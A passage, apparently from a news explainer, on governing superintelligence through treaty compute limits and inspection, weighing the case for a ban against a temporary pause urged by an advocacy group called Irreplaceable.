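Better training methods would make the limit less useful. If they cut the computing needed by two thirds every year, after three years 1,000 chips could match the same run in about 107 days. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites, and governments would have to keep lowering the treaty's limit. The lower limit would begin to restrict ordinary research and business, and governments would find it harder to agree on each reduction.

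Opponents of a ban can therefore argue that it would restrain only the countries that obey it, leaving those that cheat to develop superintelligence without competition. It would also delay any medical or scientific advances that superintelligence might bring, perhaps for decades. Supporters can reply that imperfect inspection would be enough if it made cheating so slow and risky that other countries could find out and respond before the system was finished. Whether inspection could do that depends largely on how much computing power a superintelligence would need, which nobody knows.

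A temporary halt is a less demanding option. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to stop all frontier AI development, and its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But chips and research can keep accumulating during a pause. If governments lifted it without having built the means of inspection, developers could start again with more computing power than before.
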